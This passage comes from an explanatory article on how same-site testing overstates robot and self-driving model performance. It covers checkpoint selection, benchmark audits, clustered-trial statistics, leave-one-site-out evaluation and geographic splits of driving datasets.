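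The rest of the gain is harder to detect. Some checkpoints are better at the test site, perhaps because they handle its lamps or its bin height well. Choosing one of those raises the score there, including in later trials, but may not help in other buildings. The same applies to everything else the engineers adjust between tests, such as the robot's speed, the image cropping and how often the policy recomputes its movements. After a year of such adjustments, the engineers can have fitted a policy to a warehouse without training it on any episodes from there.

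### Collecting data where the test failed

Suppose a robot succeeds in 90 of 100 test picks in the third warehouse, and eight of the ten failures involve shrink-wrapped bottles in the back corner of a bin. The obvious response is to record 50 new picks of shrink-wrapped bottles in that corner, retrain, and run the 100 picks again. This makes the robot work better in that warehouse. But the hardest test cases have become training cases, so the new score no longer shows how the robot copes with a difficulty it hasn't practised. The Siemens team in Erlangen also worked this way.

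Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) turned the practice into a method in *Mulligan*. They noticed that failures cluster. For example, one policy succeeded 86% of the time, and 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. Their system evaluates the policy, puts the objects back exactly where it failed, and has a person correct the robot or demonstrate the task from there. It uses the remaining episodes for the starting positions farthest from any it has tried. Combined with a learned score for choosing between possible movements, this approach raised final success on three real tasks by 10 to 34 percentage points over a standard method of learning from human corrections.

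Ankile and colleagues drew new starting positions for every evaluation, so the gains did not come from retesting on the same positions, the crudest form of leakage. The evaluators also did not know which method they were scoring. But the tasks and equipment stayed the same, so the gains of 10 to 34 points are evidence only about those three setups.

Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Keep or Roll Back?*, measured what can happen when a loop of this sort scores its own policies. They used a driving simulator that scores a planned path from 0 to 1 by fixed rules. In each round, a learned critic chose the best of 20 proposed paths for each recorded scene, and the policy trained on those choices. The loop then scored the new policy on its own set of evaluation scenes. Three runs began with a published driving policy and lasted five rounds each. Compared with the policy they started from, all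 fifteen new policies scored 0.047 to 0.058 higher on the loop's evaluation scenes but 0.075 to 0.107 lower in Boston, which supplied no training data.

Most of the false gain came from fitting particular recordings, and a test on other drives in the same cities would have revealed it. On unseen recordings from the training cities, the same policies lost 0.038 to 0.064, about 70% of the gap between the loop's own scenes and Boston, the new city. The critic's mistakes do not explain the false gain either. Huang and colleagues repeated the decisions using the true scores on the loop's own scenes, and the loop would still have kept 8 of the 15 worse policies.

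A loop can also produce real gains. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues started with a weaker policy and gave it 20,000 new scenes of expert driving in each round. The first-round candidates all improved in Boston, by 0.029 to 0.043. One likely reason is that this loop added new driving to learn from, whereas the other trained the policy on choices among its own proposals. Collecting fresh human demonstrations in a warehouse after a failed test is closer to the successful loop, but the operator can't be sure the policy has improved at other sites without testing it there.

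### Overlap through pretraining

Leaving the twelfth warehouse out of fine-tuning achieves little if the base model has already trained on recordings from it, and the operator may never find out. A leasing company that had robots there two years ago could have sold its recordings to the model's maker, and makers rarely list every building in their training data. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026), which compares 12 vision-language-action models, could not check the full pretraining data of any of them, so it could not rule out overlap with its test tasks. Its fine-tuning used no tasks or scene layouts from the test scenarios, but the base models could still have seen them in pretraining.

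Some evidence suggests that pretraining affects a robot's later behaviour. Xing and colleagues asked three policies trained on the Open X-Embodiment pool to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the pool's collections. All three instead tried to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in another collection. Falling back on earlier training hurt the policies here, but it would raise their scores if the test matched the collection they fell back on.

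### Testing in a simulated copy

Real trials are slow, so an operator might scan the twelfth warehouse, build a simulated copy with the same shelves, bins and camera positions, and run 10,000 picks overnight. This provides enough trials, but if the training data includes episodes from the real warehouse, a test in the copy is still a same-site test. Conversely, if engineers generate training episodes in the copy, the real warehouse becomes a seen site even if no robot has recorded anything there.

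*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the earlier camera study, gives the clearest measurement of this effect. It audits five simulated benchmarks, including SimplerEnv, which reproduces two real laboratory setups. The measurement comes from a SimplerEnv test with four tasks, such as stacking blocks or moving a carrot, each with 24 fixed starting arrangements, for 96 trials in total. The rules don't say where training data must come from, but entrants normally train on recordings from a real robot, so a high score looks like successful transfer from real laboratories to an unfamiliar simulator.

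Jiang and colleagues used that freedom to train a separate 22-million-parameter policy for each task on 120 scripted demonstrations from the same simulator. Each starting arrangement had five demonstrations, with the objects shifted by about 2.5 millimetres and turned by up to 15 degrees. Together, the four small policies succeeded in 91 of 96 trials, compared with 92 for X-VLA, a general model with 900 million parameters and broad pretraining.

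This result isolates the effect of recording training data at the test site, because Jiang and colleagues did not choose between checkpoints and used no robot data from elsewhere. Every test arrangement had five near-copies around it in the training data, so replaying the closest demonstration would probably have been enough. Jiang and colleagues also trained a small model of about 90 million parameters on the usual real-robot recordings, and it solved none of the trials. The two small models differ in design, so the gap between 0% and 95% does not precisely measure how much the nearby data helped, but most of the gap must come from that data. Jiang and colleagues adjusted their demonstration script until it produced a high-scoring policy, and they present the 91 only as proof that such a score is possible.

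The same audit includes a test of habits that a fixed setup allows. Jiang and colleagues took SimplerEnv's stacking task and changed one thing at a time, using only conditions that were about as common in the training data as the official ones. They ran 288 trials for each policy and condition:

| Policy | Official test | Blocks start on a support | Colours in the instruction reversed | Random positions and arm pose |
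|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 59.7% | 31.3% | 53.1% | 55.6% |
| Dexbotic | 44.8% | 27.4% | 47.6% | 38.9% |
| InternVLA-M1 | 25.3% | 20.8% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| CogACT-Base | 20.8% | 22.2% | 9.7% | 10.8% |

The two stronger policies handled the reversed instruction but succeeded much less often when the blocks started on a support. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a single fixed camera makes height hard to judge, so the policies may move as if every block were on the table. If a policy does this, tests in a warehouse whose bins all stand at one height would not reveal it.

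### Reusing the same test for years

CALVIN, another of the audited benchmarks, already holds out something like a site, since policies train in three simulated table scenes and are tested in a fourth. They are given chains of five instructions, and their score is the average number completed per chain. During training the blocks can start anywhere within a range, but in the test they always start in the same places. Jiang and colleagues drew new block positions from the training range and changed nothing else. X-VLA's average fell from 4.17 tasks to 3.14, and the share of chains it finished fell from 71% to 46%. The averages of two older models also fell, from 3.24 to 2.50 for GR-1 and from 2.37 to 1.87 for RoboFlamingo.

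The new positions were all within the range seen in training, so this experiment isolates dependence on the test's own arrangement. This dependence can arise without training on the test. Jiang and colleagues attribute it to researchers keeping, over years, the designs and settings that scored well on those block positions. They note that later policies lost more, which fits that explanation. The pattern is weaker than it looks, though, because the later policies also had higher original scores. As a share of the original score, the three drops are 21%, 23% and 25%. The fixed positions may also be easier than average, which would lower all three scores on the new positions without any overfitting.

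They tested for a narrower kind of memorization, that of the exact test cases. On LIBERO, the most popular of the five benchmarks, with 79 papers reporting results in March 2026 alone, they drew new starting states from the program that had generated the official ones and ran 10,000 trials for each of three policies. Success rates changed by −0.62, +0.30 and −0.14 percentage points, which is within the noise. Drawing new task sequences on CALVIN also changed results little, by at most 0.11 tasks. They found almost no memorization of the exact test cases, despite the heavy reuse.

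*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that LIBERO scores above 90% largely reflect rote memorization. It changed the scenes and instructions and found that high scores dropped. Jiang and colleagues object that those changes go beyond the training data, so the drop could be an ordinary failure to generalize. Whether the cause is memorization or poor generalization matters less to an operator, because a new warehouse also goes beyond the training data.

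Evidence against LIBERO comes from a small model with about 90 million parameters that cannot read. It received a number identifying the task instead of a written instruction. It averaged 97.6% across four groups of tasks and came within one percentage point of the best published result in three of them. OpenVLA, a general model with 7 billion parameters, scored between 54% and 88%. So the small model did well by recognizing the task, without understanding an instruction. This approach depends on a small, fixed set of tasks in similar scenes. On RoboTwin 2.0, where objects and scenes vary far more, the small model reached about 60%, while the best published result was 96%.

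The 97.6% is also partly a result of checkpoint selection. LIBERO has no separate validation set, so Jiang and colleagues reported the best of several checkpoints on the test itself, as the rules allow. The final checkpoints, with no selection, averaged 95.1%. That 2.5-point difference is large for a benchmark where the leading scores are all close to 100%. Jiang and colleagues calculate that published scores alone can establish statistical significance for only 19.8% of the claimed improvements on LIBERO, compared with 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0.

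## How can the overstatement be measured?

The familiarity gain combines most of these effects into one number. At a given site, it is the success rate of a policy trained with that site's data minus the success rate of a matched policy trained without it. Both policies work in the same building, with the same bins, lamps and products, so any real difference between them comes from their training. If a policy trained with the fourth warehouse's data succeeds there 95% of the time and the matched policy 80%, the familiarity gain there is 15 points. The average gain over all twelve warehouses estimates how far the operator's same-site score overstates the success rate in a similar thirteenth building.

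The engineers must keep the matched policy out of the fourth warehouse entirely. If they choose its checkpoint by running it there, it will be slightly adapted to that warehouse too, and the measured gain will be too small.

### Comparing seen sites with unseen ones

Training a second policy is expensive, so developers more often train one and compare its scores at seen and unseen sites. Suppose the operator's policy succeeds 95% of the time in the fourth warehouse and 75% of the time in a newly signed building. The missing training data may explain part of the 20-point gap, but the new building may also have deeper bins and more shrink-wrapped goods, so even a policy trained there would reach only 85%.

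*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under distribution shift, illustrates the problem with a model that finds wheat heads in photographs of fields. It is trained on photographs from Europe and tested on photographs from elsewhere, including North America. Farmers in some regions grow wheat more densely, which makes the heads harder to tell apart. If the test regions are harder, the model will score worse there than in Europe, but so would a model trained on the test regions.

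The WILDS team kept the test photographs fixed and replaced some of the European training photographs with others from the test regions, keeping the training set about the same size. Test accuracy was 63.3% with the local photographs and 49.6% without them. Both models were tested on the same fields, so the difficulty of those fields can't explain the 13.7-point gap.

Differences in difficulty between sites can also hide a familiarity gain. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, used 103,438 electrical recordings of the heart from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. They trained each model to diagnose heart conditions on one source and tested it on the other four. Models trained elsewhere scored highest at Shandong Provincial Hospital, and some did better there than on new patients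 from their own source. For those models, subtracting the unseen score from the seen score would give a negative familiarity gain. Shandong's recordings were probably easier, since about 60% of them were labeled "normal".

The simple comparison works better with many sites divided at random into seen and unseen, because the two groups then tend to be about equally difficult. *WILDS* accepts it for photographs from a large number of wildlife cameras. Twelve warehouses are too few. If their difficulty varies with a standard deviation of 8 points and the operator picks six at random for training, chance could easily make one group up to nine points easier than the other.

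### The two-site example

A small operator has two sites, A and B, and trains one policy at each. It then tests both policies at both sites:

| | Tested at site A | Tested at site B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A, trained at site A | 92% | 70% |
| Policy B, trained at site B | 75% | 85% |

An engineer who has only policy A would compare 92% with 70% and report that the policy loses 22 points at an unfamiliar site. An engineer who has only policy B would compare 85% with 75% and report a loss of 10 points. The estimates differ because site A is easier than site B. Policy A was trained at the easier site and then tested at the harder one, so the difference in difficulty adds to its loss. The same difference reduces the loss for policy B, which was trained at the harder site.

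Comparing the two policies at the same site removes this problem. The policy with local data scores 92 − 75 = 17 points higher at site A and 85 − 70 = 15 points higher at site B. The average difference, with the two sites weighted equally, is 16 points.

The same answer comes from a little algebra. Let *g* be the familiarity gain and *d* the number of points by which site A is easier than site B. Then:

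- policy A's loss away from home: *g* + *d* = 22
- policy B's loss away from home: *g* − *d* = 10

Adding the two lines gives *g* = 16 and subtracting them gives *d* = 6, assuming the gain is the same at both sites. Four numbers aren't enough to tell whether the 17 and the 15 reflect a real difference between the sites or policy A is one point better than policy B everywhere.

Comparing failure rates, as well as the difference in percentage points, helps show the size of the overstatement. At site A, the policy trained without local data fails on 25% of picks and the one trained with it fails on 8%, so a customer there would see about three times as many failed picks as the result with local data suggests. At site B the rates are 30% and 15%, so the failures only double, although the gains from local data are similar at the two sites (17 and 15 percentage points).

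### Why the policies need equal amounts of data

Suppose policy B had trained on half as many episodes as policy A and was therefore 6 points worse everywhere, scoring 69% at site A and 79% at site B. The apparent gain would be 23 points at site A and 9 at site B, so testing at only one site would be badly misleading. The average would still be 16 points, because the shortfall raises one figure and lowers the other by the same amount.

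That cancellation can easily fail. A policy trained on half the episodes also has half as many from its own site, so it would probably lose more points there than at the other site. If policy B lost 10 points at site B and 4 at site A, the gains would be 21 and 5, and the average would fall to 13.

The operator with twelve warehouses faces a version of this problem. Its ordinary policy trains on 12,000 episodes, while a policy that leaves out the fourth warehouse trains on 11,000. The extra 1,000 episodes would probably help a little in any building, because they contain more bottles, grasps and recoveries from mistakes. To measure the effect of familiarity alone, the operator should train the policy that includes the fourth warehouse on 11,000 episodes too, by dropping 1,000 from across the fleet. *WILDS* matched its training sets in a similar way, but notes that a model trained on a mixture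 has to fit all the sites at once and may do worse at the test site than a specialist would. The comparison may therefore underestimate the gain from familiarity.

### Noise in the gain itself

Each of the four scores in the table comes from 100 trials and has its own margin of error. Policy B's 10-point loss has a 95% interval from about −1 to 21, so the true loss could be zero. The balanced average uses all 400 trials and comes to 16 points, plus or minus 8.

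The engineers can reduce the noise by testing both policies from the same starting arrangements. A hard arrangement, such as a bottle wedged in a corner, will then usually lower both scores, so its effect largely cancels out in the difference. *Beyond Binary Success* warns that this helps only if the two policies tend to do badly on the same arrangements. If one does well where the other does badly, the difference becomes noisier than it would be with separate arrangements.

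*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* summarizes a protocol that suits such a comparison. The team writes the success criteria before the first trial and matches the starting positions by overlaying camera images. It alternates the policies within one session, because otherwise one might run in the morning and the other in the afternoon, when the sun comes through the loading door. Someone who did not write the criteria scores the runs without knowing which policy is which, and the team reports counts instead of percentages.

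A gain measured this way still depends on the two particular policies trained, because retraining policy A on the same data with a different random seed would change its scores somewhat. *Physical AI*, the survey by Gao and colleagues, recommends choosing what to repeat based on the claim being made. Repeated trials show how much one policy varies from run to run, repeated training shows how much the training process varies, and only testing at more sites shows how much results vary between sites. Later sections describe studies that used matched policies to measure the effect of place in driving and in homes.

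### A model in which success varies by site

An operator that has measured an average success rate over several sites also needs to know how uncertain it is. Suppose the operator runs 200 trials in each of five held-out warehouses, and 800 of the 1,000 succeed. The usual formula for a success rate gives a 95% interval of about 2.5 points either side of 80%. That formula treats the trials as independent, but trials in the same building share its lamps, floor, bins and stock.

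In a simple model of the dependence, each site has its own true success rate, and these rates vary around a mean *μ* with a standard deviation *τ*. Within a site, each trial succeeds or fails independently at that site's rate. If *μ* is 0.80 and *τ* is 0.08 for the five warehouses, sites typically differ from the mean by about 8 percentage points.

Score each success as 1 and each failure as 0. A trial at a randomly chosen site succeeds with probability *μ*, so its variance is *μ*(1 − *μ*), or 0.16. Two trials at different sites have nothing in common. Two trials at the same site share that site's rate, and their covariance is *τ*², or 0.0064. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, is the part of the total variance that lies between sites:

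- *ρ* = *τ*² / (*μ*(1 − *μ*)) = 0.0064 / 0.16 = 0.04

Medical researchers use the same quantity when they study patients grouped by clinic. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* defines it as the variance between clinics divided by the sum of the variances between and within them. It is 0 if patients at one clinic are no more alike than patients at different clinics, and 1 if all the patients at a clinic are identical.

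A correlation of 0.04 looks negligible, but it applies to every pair of trials at the same site. The variance of an average over *m* trials is the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by *m*². There are *m* variances of 0.16, and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of 0.04 × 0.16. With 200 trials, that is 200 variances and 39,800 covariances. The sum simplifies to:

- variance of a site's average = (*μ*(1 − *μ*) / *m*) × (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

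The part before the multiplication sign is the variance that independent trials would give. The part after it, 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, is the design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance. For 200 trials per site it is 1 + 199 × 0.04 = 8.96. Averaging over five sites divides the variance by five but leaves the design effect unchanged, so the 1,000 trials give the same variance as 1,000 / 8.96, or about 112, independent ones.

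### The wider intervals

The standard error of the average, which is the typical distance between the measured and true values, is about 1.3 points if the 1,000 trials are independent and 3.8 points once the model includes differences between sites. A 95% interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, but the correct multiplier here is 2.78 because the operator has to estimate the spread between sites from only five scores. The interval is then about 10.5 points either side, so the average over all similar warehouses could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

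The uncertainty is even larger for the thirteenth customer, who cares about only one building. The 3.8-point error in the average and the 8-point spread of individual buildings around that average combine to about 8.9 points. Multiplying by 2.78 gives roughly 25 points either side of the average, or a range of 55% to 105%. The range goes past 100%, the highest possible success rate, because the calculation uses a symmetrical bell curve. The lower end is what matters to the customer.

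More trials in the same buildings hardly help. The table uses the same 80% mean and 8-point spread throughout:

| Sites | Trials at each | Total trials | Worth in independent trials | 95% margin for the average | 95% margin for one new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 57 | 14.7 points | 27 points |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 112 | 10.5 points | 25 points |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 124 | 10.0 points | 24 points |
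| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 338 | 4.6 points | 17 points |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 568 | 3.4 points | 16 points |

Going from 1,000 trials to 10,000 at five sites narrows the margin for the average by only half a point, because no number of trials at those sites can give more information than 5 / 0.04 = 125 independent ones. Spreading the original 1,000 trials over twenty sites cuts the margin by more than half. The margin in the last column levels off at about 16 points, because even an operator that knew the average and the spread exactly could not predict whether the next building would be one of the good ones.

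Travel and set-up make new sites expensive, and medical surveys face similar costs. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes a Vermont survey in which laboratory data were cheap to collect once a practice had enrolled, so the researchers collected them for about 121 patients per practice. Interviews cost much more, so they interviewed only about 14 or 15 patients per practice. Robot trials are more like the interviews, because each additional trial at a site is also expensive.

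None of this applies to a claim about the five buildings alone. *Beyond Binary Success* points out that repeated trials in a single environment are independent samples if the claim covers only that environment. The 2.5-point margin is therefore reasonable for the five customers who own those warehouses, as long as conditions stay the same. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines a policy's performance as its average over a distribution of environments, and its confidence intervals assume that evaluators draw each test environment independently from that distribution. For a claim about all warehouses, the operator therefore has a sample of only five environments, however many bottles its robots picked up in them.

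### Where the 8 points come from

The 8-point spread is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. If the spread were 4 points, *ρ* would be 0.01 and the 1,000 trials would be equivalent to about 334 independent trials. If it were 16 points, *ρ* would be 0.16 and they would be equivalent to about 30.

Few robotics papers publish enough detail to estimate how much success rates vary between sites. *Robot Utility Models* (2024) does. It tested policies in 25 new set-ups, each with its own door, drawer, bag or other object, and listed the successes out of ten for each. The average was 90%, and individual set-ups ranged from 60% to 100%. The standard deviation was about 12 points, but with only ten trials per set-up, chance alone would produce about 9.5. Subtracting the variance due to chance leaves a real standard deviation of roughly 8 points. This estimate is rough and mixes differences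 between rooms with differences between objects and tasks, so results could well vary less across warehouses that all handle similar goods.

The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes how little others report. RoboArena, which ran thousands of trials across seven institutions, published neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy. The survey also quotes the protocol above on the "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise" because they run too few trials. Testing at too few sites would add to the problem, and a reader can't detect that from a single pooled percentage.

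### Methods for grouped trials

The most common remedy is to analyse groups of trials instead of single ones. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark of industrial tasks, a robot does a series of jobs and the scene isn't reset between them, so a box the robot drops during one job may be in its way during the next. The paper recommends treating each whole run as one observation or modelling the dependence between jobs.

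*Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) evaluates models that predict what will happen next in a video. Its 27,000 trials come from only 704 videos, and it uses a cluster bootstrap. A program draws 704 videos at random from the original 704, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score with all the trials from each video drawn. It does this 10,000 times and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the scores. Because each video's trials are included or left out together, the range reflects the differences between videos.

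The method works less well with just a handful of warehouses. Five sites allow only 126 different draws, and a draw can't contain any kind of building that the original five lacked. *HolidayFactory 1.0* gives a similar warning about cluster-robust error bars, which use a formula that adds the covariances within each group to the ordinary variance.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested that formula on simulated language model exams in which several questions concern the same passage of text. They knew the true score in every simulation, so they could count how often each method's interval contained it. With few questions, both the ordinary and the cluster-robust intervals were too narrow. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian one that modelled the differences between passages gave intervals of the right width at every sample size.

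The exam simulation uses a model close to the one for warehouses. Each passage has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which only allows values from 0 to 1 and so would avoid the impossible 105%. The passages differed much more than the warehouses do, with an intraclass correlation of around 0.5 in a typical simulated exam, compared with 0.04 here. The ordinary formulas would therefore probably be less inaccurate for the warehouses, but their intervals would still be too narrow with five sites.

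### What success at every new site proves

Some customers don't mind whether the average is 80% or 85%, but want to know that the robots will work in their building. Suppose that the operator calls a site a success if the robots there complete at least 75% of their picks, and that the policy succeeds at all five held-out warehouses.

The usual formula for a confidence interval fails when every trial succeeds. As Bowyer and colleagues point out, the interval shrinks to zero width, which would mean the operator was certain of passing everywhere. The bound can instead be calculated exactly. If the policy would pass at a fraction *q* of all warehouses, the chance that five warehouses drawn at random all pass is *q*⁵, which is about 5% when *q* = 0.55 and smaller when *q* is lower. Passing at all five therefore supports, with 95% confidence, only the claim that the policy would pass at about 55%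 or more of warehouses.

If a policy succeeds at all *n* test sites, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit on the share of sites where it works is the *n*th root of 0.05. That limit is 78% for twelve sites and 86% for twenty. *Physical AI* gives 83.2% for twenty out of twenty because it uses a two-sided interval, which is stricter. To claim that the policy works at at least 95% of sites, the operator needs it to succeed at all of 59 sites, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If the policy fails at one site, the operator needs 93 sites in all.

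The calculation assumes that the operator drew the sites at random from the buildings it hopes to serve. If it tested at the five customers keenest to have robots, the 55% figure applies only to keen customers. The calculation also assumes that each site's pass-or-fail verdict is correct. With 20 trials at a site, a policy whose true success rate is 70% will often pass by luck.

### Leave-one-site-out

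Few operators can keep five sites permanently out of training. Leave-one-site-out testing instead trains twelve policies, each on eleven of the twelve warehouses, and tests each policy at the warehouse left out. This allows every site to be used for both training and testing. All twelve policies must start from the same base model and use the same settings, so that they differ only in which warehouse was left out.

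The engineers must choose the training settings without looking at the twelve scores, or choose them again in each round using only that round's eleven training warehouses. Otherwise, all twelve warehouses will have influenced the policy they report.

In *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) give the general argument for withholding whole groups of data from training. In one example, they used tracking-collar data from 43 female elk in Alberta to model the places elk choose, then tested the model by withholding either random position readings or entire animals. The model looked outstanding with random withholding because every elk had readings in both the training and the test data. When they withheld whole animals, the scores were clearly lower and varied much more.

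They then withheld groups of elk whose home ranges did not overlap those of the training animals, and the scores fell no further. This suggests that individual animals were the right unit to leave out. An operator can use the same check. If leaving out single stations gives a score of 85% and leaving out whole buildings gives 75%, stations in the same building share something that the policy has learned. If leaving out whole cities also gives 75%, the building is probably a large enough unit, at least for cities like those.

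Roberts and colleagues also ran simulations in which they could calculate the true error, since a lower score isn't always a more accurate one. They created 100 artificial landscapes and tested models of species abundance on each. Random splits underestimated the error. Withholding whole blocks of land gave estimates much closer to the true error, provided that the blocks were considerably larger than the distance over which the model's errors resembled each other. A later study of a plant and a fish, *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for Species Distribution Modeling* (2025), checked each method against data from later dates. Random splits overstated the models' AUC, the chance that a model ranks a true case above a false one, by as much as 0.16. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

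Leinonen and colleagues provide the closest test of the question a new customer would ask. They set aside each of the five sources of heart recordings in turn and trained on the other four. Using only those four, they estimated the score on the fifth both by splitting patients at random and by leaving out one source at a time. They did this for four kinds of model and two versions of AUC. The random splits overestimated the score in all eight comparisons, by between 0.04 and 0.18 on average. Leaving out sources gave average errors between −0.03 and +0.01.

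### Its bias, its cost and its instability

Leaving out a site makes the estimate slightly pessimistic. The operator will send the thirteenth customer a policy trained on twelve warehouses, but the procedure tests policies trained on eleven. The difference is probably small with twelve sites, but with three, each tested policy is trained on only two, and adding the third might have improved it a lot. Leinonen and colleagues saw signs of this for one of their four models, whose estimates were too low by 0.02 to 0.03.

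Retraining is the main burden. If one training run takes three days, twelve take about five weeks, and each policy then needs real trials in the warehouse left out of its training. Roberts and colleagues recommend leaving out one group at a time where computing allows, because this keeps the most data for training. Leaving out three warehouses at a time needs only four runs, but each policy then trains on only nine warehouses, which makes the estimate more pessimistic.

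To measure familiarity gains, the operator trains a thirteenth policy on 11,000 episodes drawn evenly from all twelve warehouses, about 917 from each. At each warehouse, the operator tests this policy alongside the one trained without that warehouse's data. Both policies are trained on the same number of episodes, and comparing their results gives the familiarity gain for that warehouse.

The average across sites is unstable when there are few of them. If four warehouses score 85% and a fifth scores 60%, the fifth lowers the average from 85% to 80%. With the 8-point spread and 100 trials at each site, the 95% margin for the average is about 22 points with three sites and 6 with twelve. Leinonen and colleagues found the same instability with only four sources to leave out. Their estimates from leaving out sources varied more than those from random splits in seven of eight comparisons. The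 random-split estimates usually varied less but centered on the wrong value, and leaving out sources still had the smaller overall error in all eight.

Even these margins are approximate, because the twelve scores are not independent. Any two of the training sets share ten of their eleven warehouses, so a weakness in the shared data affects many scores at once. Afendras and Markatou (2016), in *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures*, note that drawing conclusions about this kind of error requires the variance of the estimate, for which statisticians have had to develop special methods. An operator without a statistician should at least publish all twelve scores, so that the next customer can see the worst one.

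## What happened when driving datasets were split by geography?

Self-driving cars record their position with every image, so driving researchers can check for overlap between training and test sites more precisely than most robot developers can. In the most popular public datasets, a test image is often less than five metres from the nearest training image. When several groups retrained their models on streets separate from the test streets, most scores fell, some by more than half.

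### Drawing a map from the car's sensors

Scores fell most in online mapping, in which a model uses live camera and laser scanner (lidar) data to map the lanes, road edges and pedestrian crossings around a self-driving car. The car could instead look these up in a stored map, but somebody has to keep that map up to date. Online mapping is attractive because it should work on streets nobody has mapped.

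Researchers score the drawn lines by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. A drawn line is correct if it lies close enough to a real line of the same kind. Researchers usually measure closeness by the Chamfer distance, which averages the gaps between the points on each line and the nearest points on the other. The model also gives each line a confidence score. Suppose the model draws four lines on a street with four lane dividers, and the first, second and fourth most confident lines are correct. The share of lines that are correct so far is 100% at the first line, 100% at the second and 75% at the fourth. The missed divider counts as 0. The average precision (AP) is the mean of these four numbers, or about 69.

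Researchers repeat the calculation with distance limits of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres:

- mAP = (AP₀.₅ + AP₁.₀ + AP₁.₅) / 3

They then average over the types of line. A divider drawn 80 centimetres out of place counts as wrong at the strictest limit and correct at the other two.

### The same streets in training and testing

Most mapping researchers use two public datasets. nuScenes contains 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore, covering about 5 square kilometres. Argoverse 2 contains 1,000 drives in six American cities, covering about 17 square kilometres. In both, each drive belongs to either the training set or the test set. This is a fair way to test whether a model can detect cars and pedestrians, which will have moved by the next drive. But the recording cars often returned to the same roads, so the same roads can appear in both sets.

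*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) measured how closely the locations in validation and test data overlapped with those in training data. In nuScenes, 79% of validation samples and 86% of test samples lay within 5 metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, the figures were 45% and 42%. Other researchers had already divided nuScenes by area, starting with Roddick and Cipolla in 2020. Lilja and colleagues added a detailed study of how the overlap had affected the leading models.

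They divided each city into regions by hand and gave each region to training, validation or testing, balancing the three sets for the type of neighbourhood. Overlap fell to about 1% in nuScenes and to zero in Argoverse 2. They also made harder splits. In Argoverse 2 these hold out whole cities, such as Pittsburgh or Miami. Boston makes up more than half of nuScenes, so there they kept Boston in training and held out districts of Singapore. The table gives the mAP of MapTRv2, a leading model, when it uses cameras alone:

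| Where the test streets are | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original split | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| New streets in the same cities | 26.2 | 55.2 |
| New districts (nuScenes) or new cities (Argoverse 2) | 21.4 | 45.5 |

Every model lost accuracy on new streets. The average drop was more than 35 points on nuScenes and 12 on Argoverse 2, and adding lidar made little difference.

MapTRv2's score on nuScenes fell 46.5 points when it was tested on new streets in the same cities, and only about 5 more in new districts. On Argoverse 2 it fell about 10 points at each step. The total drop was larger on nuScenes partly because its original split had more overlap between training and test locations. The model had also trained on only 5 square kilometres of road, so it had seen little variety and drew unfamiliar streets badly wherever they were. Lilja and colleagues conclude that nuScenes is too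 small for training current mapping models. This wasn't apparent from the original scores, which were higher on nuScenes than on Argoverse 2. A robot operator with data from a few similar buildings could be misled in the same way, because its same-site score could be higher than a larger fleet's even if it had no advantage in a new building.

### Signs that the models remembered streets

Lilja and colleagues changed the training and test streets together, so harder test streets could explain part of the drop. But some of their other results are hard to explain without memorization.

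In one nuScenes scene, a MapTR model (the predecessor of MapTRv2) trained on the original split correctly drew a side branch from the car's road to a parallel one, though none of the cameras could see it. It also drew a lane divider hidden behind trucks and barriers. MapTR uses images from a single moment, so it could not have picked up either feature from earlier in the drive. The same model trained on the new split drew neither. The first version probably recognized the location, perhaps from buildings or signs, and reproduced the road layout it had learned there, in effect using the kind of stored map that online mapping is supposed to replace.

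Developers normally train on the two images per second that nuScenes labels. In another experiment, Lilja and colleagues added the images in between, which gave them four times as many, and kept the number of training steps about the same. The extra images show the same streets from a few metres further along. They raised MapTRv2's score by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 on the new one. A team that looked only at the original split would have overestimated the value of the extra images. An operator could make the same mistake by recording thousands more episodes at stations it already covers and testing only there.

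*AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) checks whether the test streets had simply become harder. The model, which combines the car's sensors with aerial photographs, scores 84.4 on the original nuScenes split and 54.7 on a geographic one. On the original split's test samples that lay outside the training area, it scored 54.0, almost the same as on the geographic split, so the loss in this case came from unfamiliar streets. When the model had to map a larger area around the car, it scored 90.1 inside the training area and 39.3 outside it, although only 202 samples lay outside.

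Splitting a dataset by geography doesn't remove all overfitting. *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping* (2026) measures overfitting to places separately from overfitting to road shapes, with higher scores meaning more overfitting. On the original nuScenes split, MapTRv2 scored 24.7% for places and 21.2% for shapes. Its shape score fell to 9.8% and 13.8% on two geographic splits, still well above zero. A model can therefore do well on a new street partly because the street is laid out like one in the training data.

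### What the old split got right and wrong

The ranking of the mapping models hardly changed on the new splits, so a developer who used the original split only to choose the best model would usually have chosen correctly.

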